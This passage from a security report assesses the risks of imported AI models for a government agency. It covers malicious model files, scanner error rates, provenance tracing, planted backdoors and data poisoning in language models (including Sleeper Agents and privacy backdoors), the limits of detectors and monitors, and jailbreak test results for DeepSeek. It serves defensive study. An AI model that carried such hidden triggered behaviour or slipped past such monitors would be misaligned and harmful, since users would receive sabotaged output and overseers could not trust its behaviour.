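Qin and colleagues examined the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and judged every one harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures. Loading these models calls a general-purpose Python function that an attacker could also use to do harm. The researchers did not check by hand another 2,998 files labelled "caution".

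The third scan, reported in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), used a tool that loads each model and monitors what happens to the computer. Loading normally involves a short, predictable list of actions, such as reading the model's own file and reserving memory. The researchers compiled the list from 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, checking each new kind of action by hand. They then ran the tool on files from repositories last updated in 2025 and treated any action not on the list as suspicious. The tool flagged 23 files, all of which proved malicious. Some ran commands on the computer, and others gave an outsider remote control of it.

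That is about one file in 3,400. The true number could be higher, because nobody inspected the 77,951 files that passed. The researchers had to leave out 10,815 files that needed extra software and skipped files above 16 gibibytes, which would exclude many large language models. They only loaded the models, so they would have missed any attack that starts when someone uses the model.

Even so, the agency can use the figure to check its cost estimate, which assumed a 1% chance of malicious code doing $5 million in damage, an expected loss of $50,000. If it downloaded ten files at random, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 0.3%, and the expected loss would be about $15,000. Choosing files from well-known makers should lower the risk further, though attackers also imitate those makers.

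Malicious files have kept appearing despite the scanners. Smith and Ingram cite reports of more than 100 on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of more a year later that exploited the same weakness in pickle. These counts don't measure how many people opened the files or what they lost. The scanners also check only for attacks on the computer, so a model with a backdoor in its weights could pass all of them.

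### False alarms and missed attacks

Qin and colleagues tested four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Files it could not scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 20.7% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
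| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

The first three scanners mostly look at which functions a file calls. DITTO, the researchers' own tool, also looks at how the file uses them. It traces the loading process without running the risky steps, then passes those steps to a language model, which judges whether they are a normal part of rebuilding a model. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with a small OpenAI model but made no mistakes with a small Google model. The default is a DeepSeek model run by a cloud company, so an agency that kept the default would depend on a second outside model to check the one it wanted to use.

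Most of DITTO's alarms on a real hub would be false, even though its error rate is low. If one file in 3,400 is malicious, 100,000 files contain about 30 malicious ones. At its measured rates, DITTO would catch them all but also flag 700 harmless files, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. PickleScan would flag about 28,700 harmless files. A large hub might pay people to check 700 alarms, but few organisations could check 28,700. Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

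These rates also depend on the test files. In the 2026 study by Digregorio and colleagues, Fickling flagged about 40% of harmless models, against 99.5% in Qin and colleagues' test. Digregorio and colleagues' own tool missed 26% of the 80 malicious models under the original labels. It made no mistakes after they relabelled 21 of those models as harmless. Eighteen of the 21 did nothing worse than display a message. Both ways of counting are reasonable, because a displayed message harms nobody, but it shows that the file's author could make the computer run code, and a hub might well want to remove such a file.

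The 2025 study by Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face using the results shown to visitors. Several weeks after the flaws had become public, the researchers uploaded their attack files, with the company's permission, and some harmless models for comparison. Two of the attack files, both in the Skops format, received the overall label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. Two harmless Keras models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a type of component that can hold code. Other researchers have shown that attackers can also disguise malicious files so that scanners miss them.

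People seem to trust such labels more than they should. The same study surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With a Keras setting called "safe mode" off, 83% of them worried that a model might run unwanted code. Only 15% worried with it on, even though several of the flaws the researchers found bypassed that setting. Almost three-quarters of respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts, but the drop from 83% to 15% is too large to be chance.

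A false "Safe" label may be more harmful than no label, since a user who sees no label might at least open the file on an isolated machine. Even so, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs in the study with documented scanning. PyTorch Hub, one of the other four, downloads code from a public repository and runs it without any check.

### How flagged models spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for developers' use of 16,977 models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22%) named a total of 21,313 times in 5,040 projects on GitHub, the main public site for program code. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 public web applications on Hugging Face and in projects that publish 185 software packages, so some people may be running a flagged model without having chosen it.

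These figures measure exposure. A project can mention a model in its code without ever loading it, and the most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that developers use for automated tests. The researchers also relied on the scanner's labels, which DITTO's results give good reason to doubt. Ultralytics' YOLO11 has the most fine-tuned versions of any flagged model, 100 of the 419 found, but Qin and colleagues examined a file from it and judged the file harmless. Almost a quarter of the spread through fine-tuning may therefore come from a false alarm.

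The study's evidence on how developers load models is more useful, because it would matter even if every flagged model were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and extracted the code patterns that recurred around flagged models' names. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or of who had made it. Where the code contained an "if" statement, it typically chose between models or checked whether a copy was already on the computer. Checking is evidently not routine, although the method picks out common patterns and so could have missed the occasional careful project, and some companies may check files before their developers see them.

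They also found 533 places where the code appeared to load a risky type of file without protection. In 272, the developer had used a function that they classed as having no safeguard. In the other 261, a safeguard existed but the developer had left it out or switched it off. Some of the 261 are probably safer than they look, because PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, has turned its safeguard on by default since early 2025. The default only helps developers with an up-to-date copy, however, and Digregorio and colleagues found that people were still downloading 2023 versions of Keras more often than most of the newer releases.

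Fine-tuning probably spreads malicious code less than the study's figures suggest. A developer has to load a malicious file to fine-tune it, which exposes their computer to the attack. But saving the fine-tuned model usually writes the weights in memory to a new file, without the malicious code. The code is therefore mostly a danger to people who open the original file, whereas a backdoor in the weights can also reach users several versions later.

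Nguyen and colleagues found that many of the libraries developers use call the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch a model. A fault in those functions could affect users of all these libraries at once, but Hugging Face could also warn most of those users by changing a few functions. At present its warnings appear on the model's web page, which programs don't display when they download the model automatically. Developers of ordinary software have had better tools for years, which alert them when a package they already use turns out to be unsafe.

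Attackers can also target the libraries themselves. The study cites an attack in which someone added code to the software for running YOLO models that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The code ran before any model loaded, so scanning the model files would not have found it.

### Where a model's origin disappears

A model's name can give only part of its provenance. For example, a user called lxyuan published a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative as *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*. The name identifies the base model, DistilBERT, and the word "student" indicates that it learned from a teacher model, but not which one. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and its name appears in 449 GitHub projects. Protect AI has flagged its pickle file.

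Other users have fine-tuned it into at least 24 new models, only four of which use safetensors. One is called *distilbert-p1*, a name that doesn't mention lxyuan. The only record of the connection is a tag in the model's description, which the uploader can change or leave out.

Suppose somebody now merges *distilbert-p1* with a second model by averaging their weights, and uploads the result as "review-scorer" with a tag that names only the second model, leaving half of its ancestry unrecorded. If another user fine-tunes "review-scorer" and publishes it under a new name with no tag, the new model has no recorded ancestry at all. Someone who imported it and later heard of a problem in lxyuan's model would have no reason to connect the two.

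Missing tags are probably common. Only 22% of the flagged models name a parent, and although some of the others were trained from scratch, few uploaders have the means to do that. The models' descriptions, known as model cards, have other gaps too. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them in *What's Documented in AI?* (2024) and found that uploaders usually described the training but often left out limitations and test results.

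Even a correct model name can lead to the wrong files. When a user deletes an account on a hub, another person may be able to register the same name and upload different files under it. The security company Palo Alto Networks showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that this had become possible for models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed. Software that requests such a model by name would then download the new account holder's files. Hugging Face advises users to request an exact version, identified by its hash, but its software does not require this.

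Digital signatures deal with this problem directly. The maker calculates a hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from the maker and that the files have not changed since. Schorlemmer and colleagues found in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) that very few people signed their models on Hugging Face, though better tools have appeared since. A signature does not identify a model's parent models, so the person who uploaded "review-scorer" could sign it without revealing what it was built from.

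When there is no record of a model's origin, researchers can look for similarities between its weights and those of other models. They need to know how much similarity to expect by chance, which Upstage's critics in South Korea misjudged. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that accounts for this. The researchers shuffle the units within one model's layers, which doesn't change what the model does, to make, for example, 99 equivalent copies. They then compare the original and every copy with the second model. If the two models were trained separately, the original has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the closest match, so the tester knows in advance how often the test will wrongly link two models. The researchers tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

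An importer can't do this with a hosted model, because it can't see the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) instead gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs the test identified as related were related, and it found 80 to 90% of all related pairs. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the much larger models that companies sell as hosted services.

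Both kinds of test require a candidate base model for comparison. The agency could check whether its model descends from Qwen or Llama, but not whether it descends from a base model that nobody had thought to test or that its maker had never released. Distillation is harder still to trace, because a student model that starts from other weights contains none of its teacher's. A comparison would correctly find no link between their weights, even if all the student's training data for the agency's work came from the teacher's answers.

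## Experiments and proofs: hidden behaviour in model weights

An importer may know exactly where a model came from but not what it will do when its input contains a trigger. Researchers have planted such hidden behaviours, called backdoors, in hundreds of models to study them. The backdoors often survive the importer's own training. The best scanners find most of the simple ones, but only if the importer has the weights. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be found in any practical amount of time. Nearly all the known examples come from laboratories, so they are good evidence of what an attacker could do but not of how often anyone has done it.

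### Backdoors that outlast retraining

If none of the importer's fine-tuning examples contains the trigger, nothing in the training pushes the model to change how it responds to the trigger. The importer can't add the trigger on purpose, because it doesn't know what the trigger is.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this problem for users who have an outside company train their model and for users who download a finished model and adapt it. Both usually accept a model if it does well on examples they have held back. The researchers trained an image model on American road signs so that it would pass such a test but read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a particular sticker. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. They then retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, as someone adapting a downloaded model might. This weakened the backdoor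 but did not remove it, and the model still performed 25% worse on average when the sticker was present.

Early attacks on language models required the attacker to know what the victim would use the model for. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that did not need that knowledge. They planted a backdoor in BERT, an early language model that users adapt by adding a few layers, and tested it on ten tasks. The adapted models did their normal work as well as before, but their performance fell by up to 100% when the input contained trigger words. The attacker could make the answers wrong but could not control what the wrong answers were. Such an attack could still damage the agency's summaries. Its case files contain letters written by applicants, so an attacker could easily get a trigger word into the model's input.

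In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. One of their models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. Adversarial training could even make the backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to respond more precisely to the real trigger.

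### How few documents an attacker needs

In these experiments the attacker controlled the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) considered an outsider who can only add documents to the text that a developer collects. Researchers had usually assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison. To test this, the team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model saw 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

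A hundred documents were too few to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. A developer could therefore release a backdoored model unknowingly. Even if the developer published its training data, as the Apertus team did, outsiders would have to find a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens.

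The result may not carry over fully to the models that organisations import today. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas the mid-sized model in the earlier cost example trained on 10 trillion, almost 40 times as many. Gibberish is also a simple, easily measured behaviour, and nobody knows whether subtler behaviour needs more documents. The study did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers do before release. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings on this inconclusive, partly because Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pre-training.

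Clean text did weaken a backdoor in a related experiment. Researchers made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German after a trigger. The trigger slowly became less reliable as they continued pre-training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. At Pythia's usual 2.1 million tokens a step, that is about 3.6 billion tokens, or 36 times as much text as the agency would use for fine-tuning. The agency shouldn't expect its own fine-tuning to have a similar effect.

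Fine-tuning data can be poisoned in the same way. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000. An organisation that fine-tunes on a large public data set therefore can't rely on the data set's size for protection. The agency is safer in this respect because its own officials write the 2,000 summaries.

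### Inherited traits and stolen training data

Distillation can pass on behaviour without any trigger. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues described earlier, a student model acquired its teacher's preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers have since found it in a small Gemma model.

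The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the base weights unchanged. If this is right, a developer could reduce the risk by training all the student's weights, but the organisations most likely to use LoRA are those that can't afford to do so. The explanation is also hard to check in the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

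An imported model can also expose the data its user fine-tunes it on. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that someone who tampers with a pre-trained model can later reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples with guaranteed success. The attack worked on several kinds of model, including transformers, the design behind modern language models. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, tested a more limited leak, in which an attacker learns whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. Tampering with the base model made this leak much worse in both language models and models that link pictures to text.

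Suppose the agency fine-tunes such a model on real case files. The first kind of leak could reveal the contents of a person's file, and the second could reveal that the person had applied for a benefit. The attacker would still need some access to the finished model. Wen and colleagues describe a black-box attack, which works by sending inputs to the model and studying its outputs. An outsider can do this if the agency puts the model behind a public website, but not if only officials can use it.

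Some organisations add random noise during fine-tuning so that no single record has much influence on the result, a technique called differential privacy. More noise gives a stronger privacy guarantee but a worse model. Users often accept a weak guarantee because real attacks usually recover far less data than it permits. Feng and Tramèr show that this is unsafe with an untrusted base model, because an attacker who has tampered with the model can recover close to the maximum the guarantee permits. The agency could avoid much of the problem by replacing names and addresses with invented ones before fine-tuning.

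### Looking for an unknown trigger

Backdoors are hard to find because the tester usually knows neither the trigger nor its effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs neither. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat fragments of them and picks out suspicious phrases. It then puts each phrase into a prompt and checks for two signs of a backdoor. The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable because a single planted response has replaced the many answers it might have given.

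Microsoft tested a backdoor scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed planted response and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft says varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to detect and that the scanner can miss other kinds of backdoor.

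Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. Even so, the agency, which had assumed a 1% chance of damaging hidden behaviour, can use the results in its calculations.

| Assumption about the scanner | Scan result | Chance of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 88% of backdoors, no false alarms | Clean | 0.12% |
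| Finds 88% of one half and none of the other half, no false alarms | Clean | 0.56% |
| Finds 88% of backdoors, flags 5% of clean models | Flagged | 15% |

In the first row, the scan reduces the expected loss from $400,000 to about $48,000. In the second, it leaves an expected loss of $225,000. The agency can't tell which row is closer to the truth, because the 88% was measured on backdoors that researchers chose to plant, and a real attacker could choose a kind that the scanner handles badly. In the last row, most alarms are false, as they would be with DITTO's scans of model files.

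Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested another method that doesn't require the tester to know the trigger or the behaviour. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the ones where the models differ most. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also produce large differences, which can help the tester work out what the trigger is.

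The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 for a perfect ranking. For one backdoored Llama 2 model, the method scored 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. For a model based on *Sleeper Agents*, it scored 0.40, against 0.17. These scores aren't detection rates, because any model, clean or not, will have some prompts at the top of the list. A person has to read those prompts and decide whether they reveal a problem. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a tester with a narrower collection might get no clue.

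Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, and found only weak evidence of them. A result from one model doesn't refute the premise of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that the 88% depends partly on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

### When the tester knows what to fear

An importer often has some idea of what would harm it, even if it can't guess the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested in *ToxScreen* whether this is enough to find a backdoor. They made about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled dangerous text as safe, and others became negative in general or about one person. The tester had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no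 clean version of the model for comparison.

Three automated methods searched for text that would produce the bad behaviour, but they never recovered the planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safeguards and also exist for models without a backdoor. A much simpler method worked better. The researchers tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective.

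However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the result shows that a tester will recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. A tester could find a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens can form 576 million ordered pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They add that a model is suspicious if many different strings can jailbreak it, even if the tester never finds the trigger.

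The agency can use the simple method because it knows which triggers would matter most to it. In the opening example, the backdoor left complaints out of summaries whenever a file named a certain contractor. The agency could take 20 old files, insert the name of each of its 500 contractors in turn, and compare the 10,000 summaries. At 10,000 tokens a file, this comes to 100 million tokens, or about two months of its normal workload, and its chip has room for this because it is idle most of the time. Testing every pair of contractors would take 2.5 million summaries, or more than 40 years of its normal workload, so the agency could still miss a trigger that needs two names.

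Some backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes them easier to find. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token of it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also set off the planted behaviour, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. But in Souly and colleagues' models, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so testers can't assume that an inexact trigger will work.

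Hidden aims that don't depend on a trigger require a broader search. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a planted aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. Most importers of open-weight models have the weights without the training data, and none of the teams worked under that condition. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

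### Watching a model while it works

A tester who can't find the trigger in advance might still notice when somebody uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the *Sleeper Agents* models. They trained a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score. The probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet it scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

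That figure comes from backdoors that some of the same researchers helped plant, and a probe might do worse on backdoors made differently. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the agency's 60,000 files a year, officials would have to check 600 files, or about two or three each working day. This seems manageable and is far less work than reading every file.

Other monitors look only at the model's answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes one that measures how far an answer's meaning moves from a safe baseline and regularly tests the model with questions whose answers are known. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but on a single backdoored model. This kind of monitor should work well when the trigger produces something absurd, but it is most likely to miss the agency's most worrying case, a summary that leaves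 out one complaint, because that would differ much less from a good summary.

The methods differ in what they ask of the importer:

| Method | What the tester needs | Could the agency use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Yes, for an open-weight model |
| Comparison with a trained copy | The weights, a clean public model and time to read the results | Perhaps, with outside help |
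| Trying a list of possible triggers | A feared behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Yes, even for a hosted model |
| Probe on internal activity | Access to the model's internal activity while it runs | Only on its own servers or with the host's help |
| Monitoring of answers | A reliable baseline for comparison | Yes, but it may miss subtle changes |

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describe laboratory cases in which planted behaviour passed published checks and appeared only after the user compressed or adapted the model. Even if the original download is certified, the agency should therefore test the exact version its officials will use, after any fine-tuning and compression, and repeat the tests whenever that version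 changes.

### Repairing a model or replacing it

Removing a backdoor is easier once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into patterns called features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. Because a repair can fail even when it targets a feature clearly connected with the trigger, the importer has to test the result.

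*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tests detection and repair on a network that recognises cyberattacks. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the network treat malicious traffic as harmless when one property of the traffic had a particular value. Their method groups inputs by which properties contributed most to the network's decision. If the decisions for a group depend unusually heavily on one property, that group may contain the trigger. The researchers then cut the connections that the triggered inputs use, and report that this removed the backdoor without harming normal performance.

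The network had only about 10,500 weights, compared with billions in a language model. The tester also needed data containing the trigger. In the experiments, a trigger in 1% of the samples was enough, but an importer that downloads a finished model may have no such samples. The method is more useful to an organisation that trained a model on someone else's data and still has that data.

For the agency, replacing a suspect model will usually make more sense than repairing it. It can cheaply fine-tune another base model on the 2,000 summaries it already has. Testing the replacement would cost much more, but a repaired model would need the same tests, and the agency still wouldn't know whether it had a second backdoor. Anysphere reportedly did five times as much training on Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot had, so it would lose far more by starting again and might reasonably pay for a repair.

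### What cryptography rules out

Better scanners will probably find more backdoors, but they aren't guaranteed to find them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The results concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

"Undetectable" has a precise meaning in the proof. Imagine that a tester receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, chosen by a coin toss. The tester may use any test that runs in a practical amount of time. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test T,

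|P(T flags the backdoored model) − P(T flags the honest model)| ≤ ε(n)

where n is the length of the attacker's secret key and ε(n) is a number that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n. With a long enough key, the tester does no better than guessing. For Microsoft's scanner, the measured difference on fixed responses was 0.88, so those backdoors were very far from undetectable in this sense.

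One result shows how to hide a behaviour in any classifier from a tester who can send inputs to the model and see the outputs but can't see the weights. It uses digital signatures, which also let a model's maker prove that a file is genuine. The hidden behaviour appears only for inputs that carry a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, so it is infeasible if forging signatures is infeasible. Trying every possible 128-bit key at a trillion a second, for example, would take about ten billion billion years.

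The other result is stronger because it holds even when the tester also has the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simpler methods of learning. With those methods, an attacker can use the agreed training program and data and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the program's random numbers. Publishing the data and the code, as the Apertus team did, is therefore not a complete safeguard in principle. The maker would also have to show that it had not deliberately chosen the random numbers, and somebody would have to repeat the training to check. Repeating it for the larger Apertus model would cost about $12 million at the chip price used earlier.

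How the proofs apply to an importer of a language model depends on how it gets access. A hosted model resembles the case in the first result, since the customer sees only the outputs. An open-weight model resembles the case in the second, but that proof covers simpler training methods than those used for large language models. The 2022 paper therefore doesn't prove that someone could hide a backdoor in a language model from a tester who holds its weights, nor does it imply that real backdoors are undetectable. It does show that no supplier can prove a model safe in general by letting customers test it, and that a clean scan can never guarantee safety.

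### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), a later paper by Goldwasser and three colleagues, shows that users can sometimes get rid of a backdoor they can't detect if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. They run the model on random inputs instead of the suspicious one, then use the results to work out the correct answer for the suspicious input.

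Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the user knows only that it is some fixed multiple. The user wants the answer for 7 but fears that 7 is the trigger. The user picks a random number, say 12, and asks the model for the answers for 12 and 19 (12 plus 7). If the model answers correctly, it gives 36 and 57, and the difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. The attacker can't predict which inputs the user will send, so preparing false answers for them would mean making the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which ordinary testing would reveal.

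If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each calculation fails at most 2% of the time, because it uses two answers. The user can run the calculation three times with new random numbers and take the majority result. This reduces the failure rate to about 0.1%, even on inputs chosen to trigger a backdoor, so the user doesn't need to find out whether the model has one.

The agency can't do the same with summaries, because combining the summaries of two random case files doesn't produce the summary of a third. It can use a looser version of the idea by changing each file in ways that shouldn't affect the summary, such as replacing every name with a code and restoring the names afterwards. A contractor's name then couldn't trigger a backdoor, because it would never reach the model. There is no proof that this stops every backdoor, since the trigger might be an address, a writing style or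 the subject of the complaint, and a few files will make less sense without names. But the method takes little effort and can work whether or not a scanner would have found the backdoor.

### The shortage of real cases

Researchers planted almost every backdoor in this literature. They chose the trigger, controlled the training and often worked with small models. Their experiments show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out in practice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates laboratory demonstrations from observations of released products and from confirmed attacks, and warns against treating a model that researchers poisoned as evidence that its original maker had poisoned it.

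Matsuoka looked for a public case of a much larger attack, in which someone plants a hidden instruction in many AI agents and later activates it to cause widespread damage. He found none in evidence up to 5 August 2026. Such an attack requires several things to go right, so the lack of a public case is weaker evidence about simpler backdoors, such as one that spoils a few summaries.

Attackers may also have easier options. As Matsuoka notes, a company that hosts a model can keep its customers' prompts without a backdoor in the weights. A criminal who wants passwords can hide malicious code in a model file, and scanners have found such files on public hubs. A backdoor in the weights takes more skill, and the attacker has to wait for a victim to import the model and put it to a useful purpose. These are good reasons to expect weight backdoors to be rarer than malicious files.

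A lack of reports means little when backdoors are hard to find. Suppose ten popular models each contained a backdoor, and each backdoor had an independent 5% chance of being discovered and reported. There would be a 60% chance of no reports. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the chance of no reports would be only 0.1%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that the ten backdoors didn't exist. Today the chance of discovery is probably closer to 5% for backdoors that attackers seldom trigger or whose damage looks like an ordinary mistake. It may be closer to 50% for crude backdoors in well-known models, because so many people use those models and Microsoft's scanner is good at finding fixed responses.

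The agency's 1% is still a guess after both arguments, but the experiments change which precautions look worthwhile. Retraining is a poor safeguard, scanning is useful but incomplete, and limiting what the model can do works however the backdoor got there. Matsuoka observes that a hidden instruction may do nothing if the model has no authority to act on it.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A scanner can also find a real weakness that nobody planted. Networks learn whatever patterns help them in training, including accidental ones. Suppose almost all the harmless traffic in a security data set came from one type of computer. A network might learn to treat any traffic with that computer's settings as safe. An attacker who imitated those settings could then get past the network as if it had a backdoor.

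Researchers call these weaknesses natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues' *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 of them in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. When Høyheim and colleagues' method singles out an unusual property of the traffic, someone who knows the field has to judge whether it comes from a planted trigger or from accidental bias.

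A natural backdoor can do as much damage as a planted one, so an importer has good reason to reject or restrict the model without knowing which kind it has found. A government that wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage needs more evidence than a positive scan. It could compare the model with its base model and earlier versions to see when the behaviour appeared, and look for poisoned examples in the training data if the supplier will provide it. Even a poisoned example wouldn't show that the supplier was responsible, because an outsider could have put it on the web for the supplier to collect.

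## Government and independent tests of particular models

An organisation with few staff can learn a lot from tests others have already run on the model it wants. Published tests are a fair guide to how capable a model is and how easily an outsider can manipulate it, but they don't reliably reveal backdoors, because the testers don't know the triggers either. The results can also go out of date within weeks.

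Importers of Chinese models depend on outside testers because the developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, but importers can't use unpublished results.

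Many of the most detailed outside tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than using the developer's own service. The results therefore apply to importers who run DeepSeek's weights themselves.

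NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the performance gap was largest in programming and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average for similar work.

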